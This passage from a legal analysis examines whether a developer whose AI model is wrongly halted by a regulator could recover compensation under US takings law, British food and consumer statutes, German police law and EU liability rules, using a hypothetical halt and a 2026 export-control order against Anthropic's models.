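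The Federal Circuit has a separate rule for cases in which officials are still deciding. An owner generally gets no compensation for ordinary delay, and a court turns to the *Penn Central* factors only if the delay was "extraordinary". *Tabb Lakes*, the wetlands case, applied this rule. Length alone doesn't make a delay extraordinary. In *Wyatt v. United States* (2001), a dispute over a coal-mining permit, the court also considered who had caused the delay and how complicated the agency's task was, and said it would rarely find a delay extraordinary without bad faith. In *Bass Enterprises Production Co. v. United States* (2004), the court held that the government owed nothing to an oil company that had waited 45 months for permission to drill near an underground nuclear waste site while federal agencies studied whether the drilling was safe.

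A delay caused by an official's mistake of law or fact may still count as ordinary delay. In *Landgate* (1998), a divided California Supreme Court found no temporary taking when the state's Coastal Commission delayed construction of a Malibu house through an erroneous decision, according to CP&DR, a California planning newsletter. The court left room for a claim if an agency's position was so unreasonable that its only purpose must have been delay. A federal judge would not have to follow *Landgate*, but a government lawyer would surely cite it.

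These cases give a regulator a reason to describe a halt as a pause for testing rather than a ban. A developer would answer that it already had a working product on the market, whereas Bass was asking for permission to start something new.

### Taking the weights or the chips

This balancing does not apply if the government takes the property itself. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that required farms to let union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, without weighing factors, that the rule was a taking because it took away the growers' right to exclude people. The length of the visits affected only how much compensation the state owed.

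Two cases from the Second World War show how much can depend on this difference. In 1943 the government took possession of coal mines to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Court made it pay, although Pewee's mine had stayed open. In 1942 officials ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would go to more urgent work such as copper mining. The order lasted until 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the gold companies nothing, because it had not occupied or used their mines. The gold companies probably lost more, and their case is the closest wartime parallel to an AI halt.

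If federal agents carried away a developer's chips, the developer would therefore have a much stronger claim than if the regulator told it to switch them off. It would also avoid the argument about the value of the parcel as a whole, as the raisin growers did in *Horne*. Claims over model weights are harder to assess. If the regulator demanded the only copy, that would look like a seizure of goods. If it demanded a duplicate and left the original running, the developer would lose secrecy but not possession. *Monsanto* dealt with secret data by asking what the company had expected, a test that favors the government.

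Even physical takings have exceptions. As *AmeriSource* showed, the government can hold goods as evidence without paying. The Supreme Court has also denied compensation for a brief, unplanned occupation of a building by troops during a riot. In *Cedar Point*, it said that governments may require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a license, so a licensed developer probably could not claim compensation for an inspector's visits.

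A regulator that wants to keep its costs down should leave the weights and chips where they are and forbid their use. Sometimes that will be less safe, for instance if thieves have already broken into the company's network.

### Pandemic closures

In response to COVID-19, governments halted thousands of lawful businesses at once, before any hearing and on uncertain evidence. Most owners who sued under the Takings Clause lost.

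In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), plaintiffs including a legislative candidate's campaign committee, a laundry and a public golf course challenged the Pennsylvania governor's order closing every business that he did not class as life-sustaining. Less than a month into the closure, the state's supreme court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* to hold that the loss was temporary and that the need to protect lives justified it.

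In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), the city had closed a Mississippi salon for about seven weeks. The Fifth Circuit found no taking, because the city had not taken over the premises or destroyed all their value. *Blackburn v. Dare County* (2023) is even closer to the running example. For 45 days in 2020, a North Carolina county barred nonresidents from entering, which kept a Virginia couple out of their beach house. The Fourth Circuit held that the county had restricted the use of the house but had not physically taken it. It then applied *Penn Central* and found that such a short emergency measure did too little economic harm to be a taking.

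Some owners never got a ruling on whether there had been a taking. In *Skatemore v. Whitmer* (2022), owners of Michigan skating rinks and bowling alleys sued over the governor's orders, and the Sixth Circuit held that state immunity barred their claim in federal court. Companies halted by a state could likewise have to sue in that state's courts.

The best-known early-stage win came from a racetrack. In 2020, North Carolina's governor limited outdoor crowds to 25 people. Ace Speedway kept racing in front of thousands and put up a sign calling one event a peaceful protest. The state's health secretary declared the track an imminent hazard, ordered it closed and went to court to enforce the order. The speedway counterclaimed, and in *Kinsley v. Ace Speedway Racing* (2024) the North Carolina Supreme Court let the speedway's claims proceed, assuming at that stage that its allegations were true.

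Ace Speedway's owners sued under the state constitution and did not bring takings claims. They relied on its protection of people's enjoyment of "the fruits of their own labor" and said that officials had singled the track out because its owner had criticized the governor. A court hearing the labor claim can ask whether the closure was a reasonable way to protect health, a question that *Lingle* keeps out of federal takings law. North Carolina also lets people sue the state directly under its constitution when they have no other adequate remedy. A developer that thinks a state regulator acted unreasonably or out of spite might therefore do better under a state constitution than under the Fifth Amendment. A developer challenging a federal halt does not have that option.

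The pandemic rulings are strong evidence of how judges treat short emergency closures, but they are an imperfect guide to mistaken halt orders. The closures applied to whole categories of business and responded to a virus that was plainly killing people, whereas the regulator in the running example stops one company because of a danger that never existed. The landlords in *Darby* did better than the closed businesses, but the judges in that case treated the eviction ban as a physical taking.

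### Banning a software service

The 2024 law on TikTok is the closest comparison for an online service. Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. TikTok sued, arguing among other things that the law took its property without compensation. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in December 2024, noting that ByteDance could sell and so had not lost everything. The Supreme Court upheld the law a month later but considered only the free speech challenge.

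Academic analysis of the ban has also covered the case where there is no buyer. On one view, the company would have lost all the value of its American business, and a court should not count its assets abroad when measuring that loss. The company should still get no compensation, because a foreign company in a field with national security implications cannot reasonably expect to be free of import controls. On this view, weak expectations should defeat a claim even when the loss is total.

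The Federal Circuit's case law gives this some support. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), engineers who lost their jobs with a Libyan oil company because of US sanctions received no compensation, and the court held that worsening relations between the two countries had put them on notice. In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), a company that had spent more than $200 million on a nuclear fuel plant also received no compensation after the government stopped the plant from operating over concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons.

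An American developer is in a better position than TikTok because it has no foreign owner, and selling the model would not satisfy a regulator who thinks the model itself is dangerous. The Supreme Court has also never adopted the proposed rule that expectations always outweigh a total loss. But if judges see frontier AI as similar to nuclear fuel, they will give the developer's expectations little weight. The June letter to Anthropic would fit the sanctions cases especially well because it relied on export controls. However, even scholars who would excuse the government from liability want it to identify the particular security concern and explain how the ban addresses it, which Commerce's letter did not do.

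### Five days, 45 days, 90 days

The length of the halt matters less by itself than how long the model would have been worth selling. Suppose the model in the running example earns a steady $60 million a day until a better one replaces it after either six or 18 months.

| Length of halt | Revenue lost | Share of an 18-month sales life | Share of a six-month sales life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $0.3 billion | 1% | 3% |
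| 45 days | $2.7 billion | 8% | 25% |
| 90 days | $5.4 billion | 17% | 50% |
| 45 days, renewed five times (270 days) | $16.2 billion | 50% | All of it ($10.8 billion) |

A five-day halt is almost certainly not a taking. The loss is large in dollars but a tiny share of the property's value, and a judge would treat the halt like closing a restaurant during a kitchen inspection.

A claim over the 45-day halt would probably fail too. If the model has an 18-month life, the share lost is about the same as in the Tahoe owners' 32 months and well below the 18% that was not enough in *CCA Associates*. Even with a six-month life, it would be hard to persuade a court that a 25% loss is enough. *Blackburn* also involved 45 days. The developer's claim is stronger for the 35 days after the laboratory found its error. But those days are only 6% of an 18-month life, so even a judge who called that delay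 extraordinary might find the economic impact too small.

For a 90-day halt, the answer starts to depend on evidence of how long the model would last. A developer that could prove a six-month life would have lost half the model's revenue, and the Federal Circuit might begin to take the claim seriously with a loss that large. It is still less than the Yanceys' 77% loss on their turkeys. The government would argue that the model's weights and know-how feed into its successor, so the whole property is a line of products that will go on earning for years. A judge would have to choose between these views without a settled rule.

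The developer's claim is strongest when the regulator renews an order repeatedly, especially if the later renewals rest on the original faulty test, with no new evidence. If the regulator extends a 45-day order five times, a court following *Arkansas* should consider all 270 days together. Even if AI legislation limits how long each emergency order can last, the government couldn't safely rely on that limit while signing a new order each time the old one ran out.

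The developer's best argument is that Stevens's reasoning in *Tahoe-Sierra* does not fit an AI model. He assumed that property recovers its value when a ban ends, which is roughly true of a lot beside a lake. A leading AI model loses value every week as competitors catch up, and customers who have moved to a rival may never return. Halting it during its best months is more like keeping a fruit grower from selling until the crop has rotted. The order also falls on one company, which gets none of the benefit that the owners along the creek shared in *First English*. The government would have to pay to lease the model for the same 90 days, and a halt causes the owner the same loss as a lease, as Rehnquist argued about the ban on building at Tahoe.

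The government's best argument is that almost every business suffers some permanent loss when officials close it. Restaurants that shut in 2020 lost customers and food, and some never reopened, yet judges overwhelmingly treated those closures as temporary. Nobody disputes that the regulator acted to protect lives. Any company selling something that might be used to kill people should expect officials to stop it occasionally while they check, and the law has long left owners to bear the losses from a short check. If selling a product that loses value quickly were enough to avoid *Tahoe-Sierra*, sellers of vaccines, fresh food and fashionable clothes could all demand compensation for brief closures.

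The government has the better argument for a 45-day halt, because the precedents favor it and the loss will usually be a modest part of what the model earns. Its argument weakens as a halt goes on, because the halt is no longer comparable to a brief check once officials have had time to run the tests again. A developer whose model was off for most of its useful life would have a serious claim, though it would be asking the Federal Circuit to treat a regulatory halt more generously than the court has treated most temporary restrictions.

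## Which losses count, and who could claim them

A developer that persuaded a court to treat its halt as a taking would still have to prove how much the government owed. In the running example, that would be much less than the $2.7 billion in lost revenue, because the halt also cuts the developer's costs and some customers buy its other products instead.

### What a halt costs

The most obvious loss is the profit on sales the developer could not make, and its size depends on what customers do while the model is off. During the June 2026 shutdown, customers could still use Anthropic's older models. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), a forecast written during the shutdown, left its estimate of Anthropic's total sales for the following May unchanged, partly because Anthropic's coding product ran on models the order did not cover.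 The forecast does not measure how many sales were actually lost.

The developer also keeps paying for computers during a halt. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing for the company's stock market listing, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A halted developer can use some of its idle chips to run an older model or train the next one. If the order stops training too, the developer can usually resume later from a saved copy, so it loses time and chip rental. If the order also required deleting the saved copies, the developer would lose the whole training run.

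Lost customers and a lost lead over rivals are harder to measure. Four days into the June shutdown, Fortune (2026) warned that foreign customers might move to models made in their own countries. FutureSearch correctly pointed out that Fable's test scores remained valid while it was off, but rivals' scores kept rising.

Investors may also mark down the company's shares. After the June order, FutureSearch cut the pessimistic end of its forecast for Anthropic's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after Commerce withdrew the controls. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion.

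A developer can't simply add these losses together, because some of them overlap. A share price already reflects the profits that investors expect, so claiming both lost profits and a fall in share price would charge the government twice. If the developer calculates lost profit as lost revenue minus the costs it avoided, that figure already includes the rent on idle chips.

Tort damages aim to put the victim where it would have been without the wrong, so in principle they cover most of these losses if the developer can prove them with reasonable certainty. The Fifth Amendment's just compensation covers only the property taken. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took and paid for a Maryland family's farmland to build an Army proving ground. The family had grown a special corn there for its canning business and could not find similar land, but the Supreme Court held that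 the government owed nothing for the loss of the business. Congress could pass a statute covering any loss it chose, though invoiced expenses would be easier to verify than estimates of lost market share.

| Loss | Tort damages, if a suit survived | Just compensation | Under a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on lost sales | Yes, with proof | Indirectly, through rental value | Practical, perhaps with a daily cap |
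| Idle computing contracts | Yes, unless lost profit includes them | Perhaps, as part of the rent | Easy to check |
| Restarted training run | Yes | Mainly if officials ordered deletion | Easy to check |
| Lost customers | Sometimes | Rarely | Hard to measure |
| Lost lead over rivals | Rarely, because it is speculative | Almost never | Very hard to measure |
| Lower share price | No, beyond the profits it reflects | No | Would duplicate other losses |

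### How courts value a temporary taking

The usual measure is the rent a willing tenant would have paid a willing owner for the same period. In *Yuba Natural Resources v. United States* (1990), the government wrongly claimed to own the minerals under a company's land, which kept the company from mining gold there for several years. The Federal Circuit awarded fair rental value and refused lost profits.

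Rent can include some costs that look like business losses. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the government took over part of General Motors' warehouse lease for a short period, and the company had to clear out its stock. The Supreme Court let it prove the moving costs, because a landlord would have charged a short-term tenant more to cover them. A developer could argue that anyone renting out its model for 45 days would likewise charge for the chips left idle.

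*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is the best precedent on lost customers. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha in 1942 to wash soldiers' clothes and kept it for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so its customers went elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that it could claim rent and the lost value of its delivery routes. Courts normally exclude this "going-concern" value, the extra worth of a business that already has customers, because an owner who loses a building can carry on somewhere else. But Kimball could not sensibly build a second laundry while waiting to get the first one back.

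Like Kimball, a halted developer is waiting to get its business back. But the Army occupied Kimball's plant, while a regulator that orders a model shut off does not occupy the developer's property. The developer can also keep serving customers with its older model, and the more customers it keeps that way, the less its situation resembles Kimball's.

A business owner can recover operating losses when the government runs the business. In *Pewee Coal*, the wartime mine seizure, the company recovered $2,241.26, the part of its losses that came from extra pay the government had ordered. Four justices reasoned that a government that takes over a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses. That reasoning would help a developer if officials took control of its model and ran it, but not if they only switched it off.

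Some courts use a formula for regulatory takings. Pleasant Grove, a city in Alabama, approved a 120-unit apartment complex and then banned new apartments after residents protested. In *Wheeler v. City of Pleasant Grove* (1987), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Georgia and Florida, reasoned that the builders had lost the return on the value that the ban removed:

compensation = rate of return × (unrestricted value − restricted value) × time

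In a 1990 case, a building project was worth $2.3 million with permission, and the land was worth $200,000 without it. The court counted only 25% of the $2.1 million difference, the share the builders would have invested themselves, because a lender would have supplied the rest. At 9.77% a year for 14 months, the builders received $59,841.

### The running example, worked both ways

The first loss to consider is the developer's profit. If customers move half of the $2.7 billion to the developer's older model, which is equally profitable, the developer loses $1.35 billion in revenue. If it avoids costs equal to 40% of that revenue, mainly for computing it can stop buying or use elsewhere, it loses $0.81 billion in profit, or $18 million a day.

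For the *Wheeler* formula, suppose a buyer would pay $30 billion for the model if it were free to run and $3 billion while it is under the halt, and that the market rate of return is 10% a year:

0.10 × ($30 billion − $3 billion) × 45/365 ≈ $0.33 billion

For the 35 days after the laboratory found its error, the figures are $0.63 billion and $0.26 billion.

The formula's result depends heavily on the restricted value. A price of $3 billion implies a buyer who fears the halt will never end. A buyer who expected it to end within weeks might pay $25 billion, which would reduce the award to about $0.06 billion.

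The $30 billion figure is also open to challenge. At $18 million a day, a model with an 18-month sales life adds only about $9.9 billion in profit. Someone might pay $30 billion if the weights and know-how would also help build later models, but that is the government's argument for treating the whole product line as the relevant property. If the developer denies that link when the court decides whether there was a taking, it would have trouble relying on it to claim the higher value when the court calculates the award. With $9.9 billion and a restricted value of zero, the formula gives $0.12 billion.

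The formula also assumes that the property keeps its value, as land usually does. A model that will be obsolete in 18 months loses about 8% of its sales life in a 45-day halt, but the formula covers only the return on the model's value, not the lost sales life. Someone who rents out a machine that wears quickly charges for the wear, so a developer should ask for rental value under *Yuba* instead. The government would object that rent calculated this way comes close to the lost profits that the court refused to award in *Yuba*. The developer's economic argument is stronger, but the court would have to accept an unfamiliar kind of rent.

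Interest could add a lot, since takings cases can last many years, as Rose Acre's 16-year case did. Just compensation includes interest from the date of the taking, whereas the FTCA excludes interest before judgment. An owner of any size that wins a takings case against the federal government can also recover reasonable legal fees.

Real evidence would be weaker than these round numbers suggest. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $47 billion when Fable came out, or about $129 million a day for everything it sold. To earn $60 million a day, Fable would have needed a little under half of that. Anthropic switched Fable off after three days on sale, so a court would have almost no sales record to use.

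### A developer that runs at a loss

The government might argue that a company losing money has no profits to lose. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge. Mowshowitz explains that the charge arose because the company's rising value made its notes, a form of debt, worth more, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period.

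A company that was really losing money before the halt can still claim, because the court compares its position with and without the halt. Suppose a developer takes in $60 million a day and spends $100 million, much of it on training its next model, so it loses $40 million a day. On the assumptions above, the halt raises that loss to $58 million a day, and the extra $18 million a day is the damage.

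The result changes if the developer sells the model for less than it costs to run, as it might to win customers. If a day's service costs $70 million and brings in $60 million, the halt saves the developer $10 million a day. The developer can then claim only for lost customers and its lost lead, which are the hardest losses to prove. The *Wheeler* formula could still produce an award, since investors pay for profits they expect later. The Federal Circuit's preference in *Rose Acre* for measuring lost value instead of lost profit would also help this developer, although the government would surely call that value speculative.

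### Switching off more than the order required

Suppose the order in the running example barred only foreigners, as Lutnick's letter did, but the developer shut the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. If foreigners account for 40% of the lost profit, the order itself caused $0.32 billion of the loss. The developer can recover the other $0.49 billion only if it proves that it had no reasonable way to keep serving Americans.

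A court might accept that for part of the halt. If the developer could have built a reliable nationality check in ten days, its American losses would count only for those ten days, and the claim would fall from $0.81 billion to $0.43 billion. In tort, judges reach a similar result by asking whether the victim took reasonable steps to limit its loss.

Anthropic would have a good defense for suspending access to Fable instead of screening its users. It faced criminal penalties for giving a foreigner access, and screening its own users would have missed many foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that people also reach a model through other companies' software and automated systems that pass requests along. The defense is weaker for Mythos, whose few approved partners might have been able to check their own staff.

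### Customers, cloud companies and shareholders

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued over the June letter. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its software team includes Canadians working from Canada, who could no longer do their jobs. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion also sought a preliminary injunction, argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, and said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes Legion's complaint that each day of the order "erodes the company's ability to survive".

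Press accounts of the suit mention no claim for damages, which the APA would not have allowed anyway. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, and no judge answered that question.

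With no other suit pending, Legion could still bring a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims until June 2032. It would probably lose because of *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price, and during the First World War the government requisitioned the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Legion's position is similar, except that Commerce did not even take Anthropic's product.

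The rule is hard on customers, but without it the government's potential bill would be enormous. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses using it that moving work to another model might mean rechecking promises to their own customers. There may be an exception if officials target a particular contract. The car dealers' claim in *A&D Auto Sales* got further in court than Omnia's because they alleged that the government had demanded the end of their own franchises. A regulator that ordered a developer to cut off one named customer might therefore face a claim from that customer.

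Cloud companies that resell a model are in much the same position as Legion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable on their platforms. Anthropic reopened its own services on July 1 and promised to restore access on the cloud platforms "as quickly as possible", according to the Free Press Journal, so their interruption lasted longer. A cloud company would have a better claim if the regulator ordered it to shut down its own servers, because it would be suing over its own property.

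Shareholders generally cannot sue for a loss that their company suffered. In *Starr International v. United States* (2017), the Federal Circuit applied that rule to Starr, a large AIG shareholder that objected to the terms of the government's 2008 rescue of the insurer. Fortune reports that Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Amazon would share in any award only through those investments. Any benefit to Amazon would be awkward because its own warning led to the order.

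Warnings to investors could also weaken a later claim. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the June restrictions in its prospectus and warned that similar actions could happen again. If a future halt led to a takings suit, a government lawyer would cite that passage to show that Anthropic had expected interruptions.

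### What the developer owes its own customers

Customers who cannot sue the government may seek compensation from the developer, which stopped supplying something they had paid for. Many commercial contracts excuse a supplier that has to obey a government order, and American courts will often excuse the supplier even when the contract does not mention such orders. For sales of goods, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, protects a seller who complies in good faith with an order "whether or not it later proves to be invalid", but courts do not always apply the code to online services.

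After the June shutdown, American customers could have argued that no order stopped Anthropic from serving them. The company would again have had to show that it had no practical alternative.

Congress has given some companies firmer protection. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work. Section 707 protects them from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline had won a jury verdict of about $24.5 million over late jets, which the manufacturer blamed on military work during the Vietnam War. The Fifth Circuit overturned the verdict and held that this protection could cover informal government requests for priority as well as formal orders. A similar provision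 in an AI halt statute would let a developer cooperate with a request to withdraw a model without worrying about damages claims from its customers, but cooperating voluntarily would still weaken its takings claim.

Section 707 did not protect Anthropic in June, because Commerce acted under export control law. The section also doesn't require the government to pay anyone. Two manufacturers that had supplied the herbicide Agent Orange under Defense Production Act orders settled with veterans and asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), explaining that the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". Copying it for AI would cost the Treasury nothing and would protect the developer from its customers' claims, but companies like Legion would have nobody to sue.

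## Laws that already pay when an emergency order proves wrong

Section 707 protects a company from its customers' claims but does not compensate it for its own losses. Some legislatures have gone further and promised to pay people who lost money by obeying an order that later proved mistaken.

As with the defenses based on danger, the developer in the basic version of the running example is most affected by whether such a promise depends on the apparent or the actual danger.

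### Closed kitchens and suspended toys

Under section 12 of the British *Food Safety Act 1990*, an officer, usually from the local council, can serve a notice immediately closing a food business if satisfied that it poses an imminent risk of injury to health. The council then has three days, counting the day of service, to ask a magistrates' court (in Scotland, a sheriff) to confirm the closure. The notice lapses if the council does not apply, and otherwise stays in force until the court rules or the council drops its application.

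The council must compensate the owner for any loss from obeying the notice unless the council applied to the court within the three days and the court was satisfied that the risk existed when the officer served the notice. The owner does not have to prove carelessness. If the two sides disagree about the right to compensation or the amount, an arbitrator decides. In England, officers now mostly use a similar power in hygiene regulations from 2013, which have the same rule on compensation.

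Section 12 would help the halted developer less than it seems to. Suppose a regulator with the same duties halted the model, applied to a court on day 2 and got a hearing on day 10. Nobody yet knew that the test was faulty, so the court would probably be satisfied that the risk was real, and the regulator would owe nothing. If investigators found the error on day 45, the developer could perhaps appeal, but the section itself does not reopen the question of payment. It also covers losses only from the officer's notice, not from the court order that replaces it. Section 12 makes officials show their evidence quickly, but it pays for a reasonable, mistaken order only if the mistake comes out before the hearing.

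Its deadlines for ending a closure may be worth more. Once the council is satisfied that the owner has removed the risk, it must issue a certificate within three days, and if the owner applies for one, the council must decide within 14 days. In the version of the running example where the laboratory finds its error on day 10, a developer that applied that day would have its model back by day 27 at the latest, provided the regulator accepted the correction. That would save 18 days and almost $1.1 billion in revenue. An AI statute would have to reword the rule, though, because the British one is written for owners who had something to fix.

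The *Consumer Protection Act 1987* comes closer to what a wrongly halted developer would want. Under section 14, an enforcement authority with reasonable grounds to suspect that goods break a safety rule can suspend their sale for up to six months. The authority, again usually a council, must pay for the resulting loss if the goods broke no safety rule and the claimant's own neglect or default did not cause the suspension. Reasonable suspicion makes the suspension lawful but does not remove the duty to compensate. An arbitrator settles disputes.

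The developer in the running example would probably win under such a rule, as long as the AI statute set a standard that its model had met. Anyone with "an interest in the goods" can claim, so a shop with suspended stock could claim alongside the manufacturer. A subscriber like Legion LegalTech, which never owned any part of Fable, probably could not. The section also bars an authority from serving a second notice on the same person for the same goods unless a prosecution or forfeiture case is pending when the first one expires.

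This is an emergency power. After a small child choked to death on part of a toy from a Kinder Surprise egg, Birmingham's council suspended sales of the eggs without consulting the manufacturer, Ferrero. In *R v Birmingham City Council, ex parte Ferrero* (1991), the Court of Appeal held that the council did not have to consult first and that Ferrero should have appealed under the Act.

British law is less generous when a minister acts for the whole country. In 1998 a boy fell ill with a dangerous strain of E. coli after eating Caerphilly cheese from a small maker in Somerset. The government banned all of that maker's cheese under section 13 of the Food Safety Act, which, unlike sections 9 and 12, has no compensation clause. Eastside Cheese, a company that had bought and matured some of the cheese, argued that officials should have used section 9, under which inspectors seize suspect food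 and the council pays the owner if a magistrate refuses to condemn it. Eastside won in the High Court but lost on appeal in 1999. A halt on a leading AI model would come from national government and would probably be more like the cheese ban than an order closing one kitchen, so a legislature that borrowed from British law would have to choose between copying section 13 and copying a section that provides compensation.

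### Germany and the danger that only seemed real

Under German police law, compensation depends partly on who is responsible for the danger. Someone whose conduct or property causes it has to accept police measures at their own expense. A bystander gets compensation if the police have to call on them because nobody else can avert the danger. An overview from Universität Heidelberg states the general principle that the authorities owe compensation only if the measure was unlawful or affected someone who was not responsible.

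German lawyers would call the owner of a safe model halted by mistake an *Anscheinsstörer*, someone who only appeared to be a source of danger. The standard classroom example is a tenant whose door the police break down because they hear screams that turn out to come from a television.

In the leading decision, on March 12, 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) held that a person who only appeared dangerous must be compensated like a bystander if the danger did not in fact exist and the person was not responsible for the appearance. The police measure stays lawful, because courts judge its legality by what a careful officer could see at the time. They judge the claim for compensation with hindsight. Wolfgang Durner, in *Entschädigungs- und Ersatzansprüche*, a lecture on compensation in police law, describes this as the prevailing view and extends it to people who were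 merely under suspicion. Lawyers apply the statutory rule for bystanders by analogy, since the North Rhine-Westphalia statute he discusses does not mention people who only seemed dangerous.

This is the clearest answer in any of these legal systems to the problem of an order that was reasonable but wrong. American takings law has no equivalent, because the court in *Rose Acre* considered the threat as officials saw it even when deciding whether the government owed compensation.

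Much then depends on who created the appearance of danger, including when the state wants to recover its own costs. *Regressanspruch bei Anscheinsgefahr oder Gefahrenverdacht* (2025), a ruling by the Bavarian administrative court VG Ansbach, arose from a flight from the police that ended in a fall onto a parked car. The court held that the state can recover costs from someone who only appeared dangerous if, in hindsight, that person was responsible for the appearance. In March 2026, another Bavarian court cancelled a bill for opening a door, in a ruling published by Gesetze Bayern, the state's online law collection.

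In the running example, the government's own software produced the false alarm, so the developer would have a good claim. Anthropic would have a harder time with the June order, because officials would answer that the company had itself created the appearance of danger through the bypass and Amodei's alleged refusal to fix it. If the court found that the bypass had created a real danger, Anthropic would get nothing. An appeal court in Nuremberg confirmed that rule in February 2025, in a case about a hospital evacuated while experts defused a bomb. According to the ruling on Gesetze Bayern, an owner legally responsible for the state of a property has to accept measures against a real danger without compensation.

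Compensation is also more modest than American tort damages. The North Rhine-Westphalian statute covers a claimant's usual earnings, and profits beyond that only where refusing them would be unduly harsh. The public body whose officials acted pays the compensation, and the ordinary civil courts hear disputes.

The Bundesgerichtshof refused to extend any of these rules to pandemic business closures. Its 2022 judgment, *Entschädigungsansprüche Gewerbetreibender für Betriebsschließungen*, concerned a restaurant and hotel owner in Brandenburg who had to close to the public from March 23 to April 7, 2020. Nobody there had been infected. The owner had already received €60,000 in emergency aid and claimed €27,017.28 plus further losses.

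The court held that the Infection Protection Act contained a deliberately short and complete list of payments. The Act compensates infected or suspected carriers whom officials bar from working, and some owners for measures taken to prevent an outbreak, but it compensates nobody for general closures once a disease is spreading. Judges could not fill the gap with police law or with the older judge-made rule that compensates people for a special sacrifice. The court left it to parliament to decide whether to cover losses on that scale from the budget. It later rejected similar claims, including, in May 2023, a hairdresser's claim for €8,000.

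The court stressed that police-law compensation is for a person whom officials single out, whereas the closures applied to an indefinite number of people. A halt order that names one developer would meet that condition. But the court also held that a special statute with its own compensation provisions displaces the general rule, at least for lawful measures. A German AI law that compensates only a short list of losses could therefore displace the 1992 rule for AI developers without mentioning it.

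Under the Infection Protection Act's clause on preventive measures, owners get no compensation if their things are contaminated or even suspected of being contaminated. An AI statute that copied this wording would exclude the developers whom the 1992 judgment protects.

The judges also remarked that generous payments might make authorities hesitate during an epidemic, because nobody could calculate the cost in advance. They took this from a legal commentary and offered no evidence for it. Germany's epidemics law of 1900, however, generally compensated owners for things ruined by disinfection, even contaminated things, to give people a reason to obey the law. Parliament ended this compensation for contaminated property in 1971 because it considered the rule too generous.

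Germany also allows a separate claim for officials' faults. The OLG München's *Begründeter Amtshaftungsanspruch wegen undifferenzierter Warnung* (2023) held Bavaria liable for warning people too broadly against ham and sausage products, and Seaside Farm made a similar complaint about a tomato warning. The Munich ruling now gives a developer only weak support. In *III ZR 24/23* (2024), also a food safety case, the Bundesgerichtshof held that a company's duty to cooperate with inspectors can limit how much officials have to investigate. A developer that held back its test results would face the same argument.

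### The European Union pays only for serious breaches

Claims against EU institutions, including those over a European Commission order, go to the EU courts in Luxembourg and cannot rely on German police law. A treaty article requires the Union to compensate for damage it causes, and successful claimants are paid from the EU budget.

The test for when EU institutions must pay damages comes from *Bergaderm* (2000), a case about a precautionary measure. A French company made a sun lotion containing psoralens, substances in bergamot oil that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. The Commission limited psoralens so strictly that the company could no longer sell the lotion, and it went into liquidation. The company argued that the Commission had misjudged the science, and it lost. The Court of Justice required a claimant to show that the institution broke a rule meant to give rights to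 individuals, that the breach was "sufficiently serious", and that it directly caused the loss. If officials have real discretion, a breach is serious enough only when they manifestly and gravely overstepped its limits, but if they have little or none, simply breaking the rule may be enough.

Two cases tested how much a company could recover after the European Commission wrongly blocked its merger. Each company had already persuaded a court to annul the decision.

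Schneider Electric, a French manufacturer, bought control of its rival Legrand in 2001. The European Commission declared the merger illegal and ordered Schneider to sell. In October 2002 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, annulled both decisions, partly because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to answer one of the objections. By then Schneider had signed a contract to sell Legrand, and the sale went ahead in December. Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion in damages.

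In 2007 the Court of First Instance ruled that the European Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach by denying Schneider a hearing. Competition Policy International noted that the court did not reach the same conclusion about the Commission's economic mistakes. The court awarded Schneider the costs of taking part in the reopened investigation and two-thirds of the price cut it had given its buyer in return for delaying the sale.

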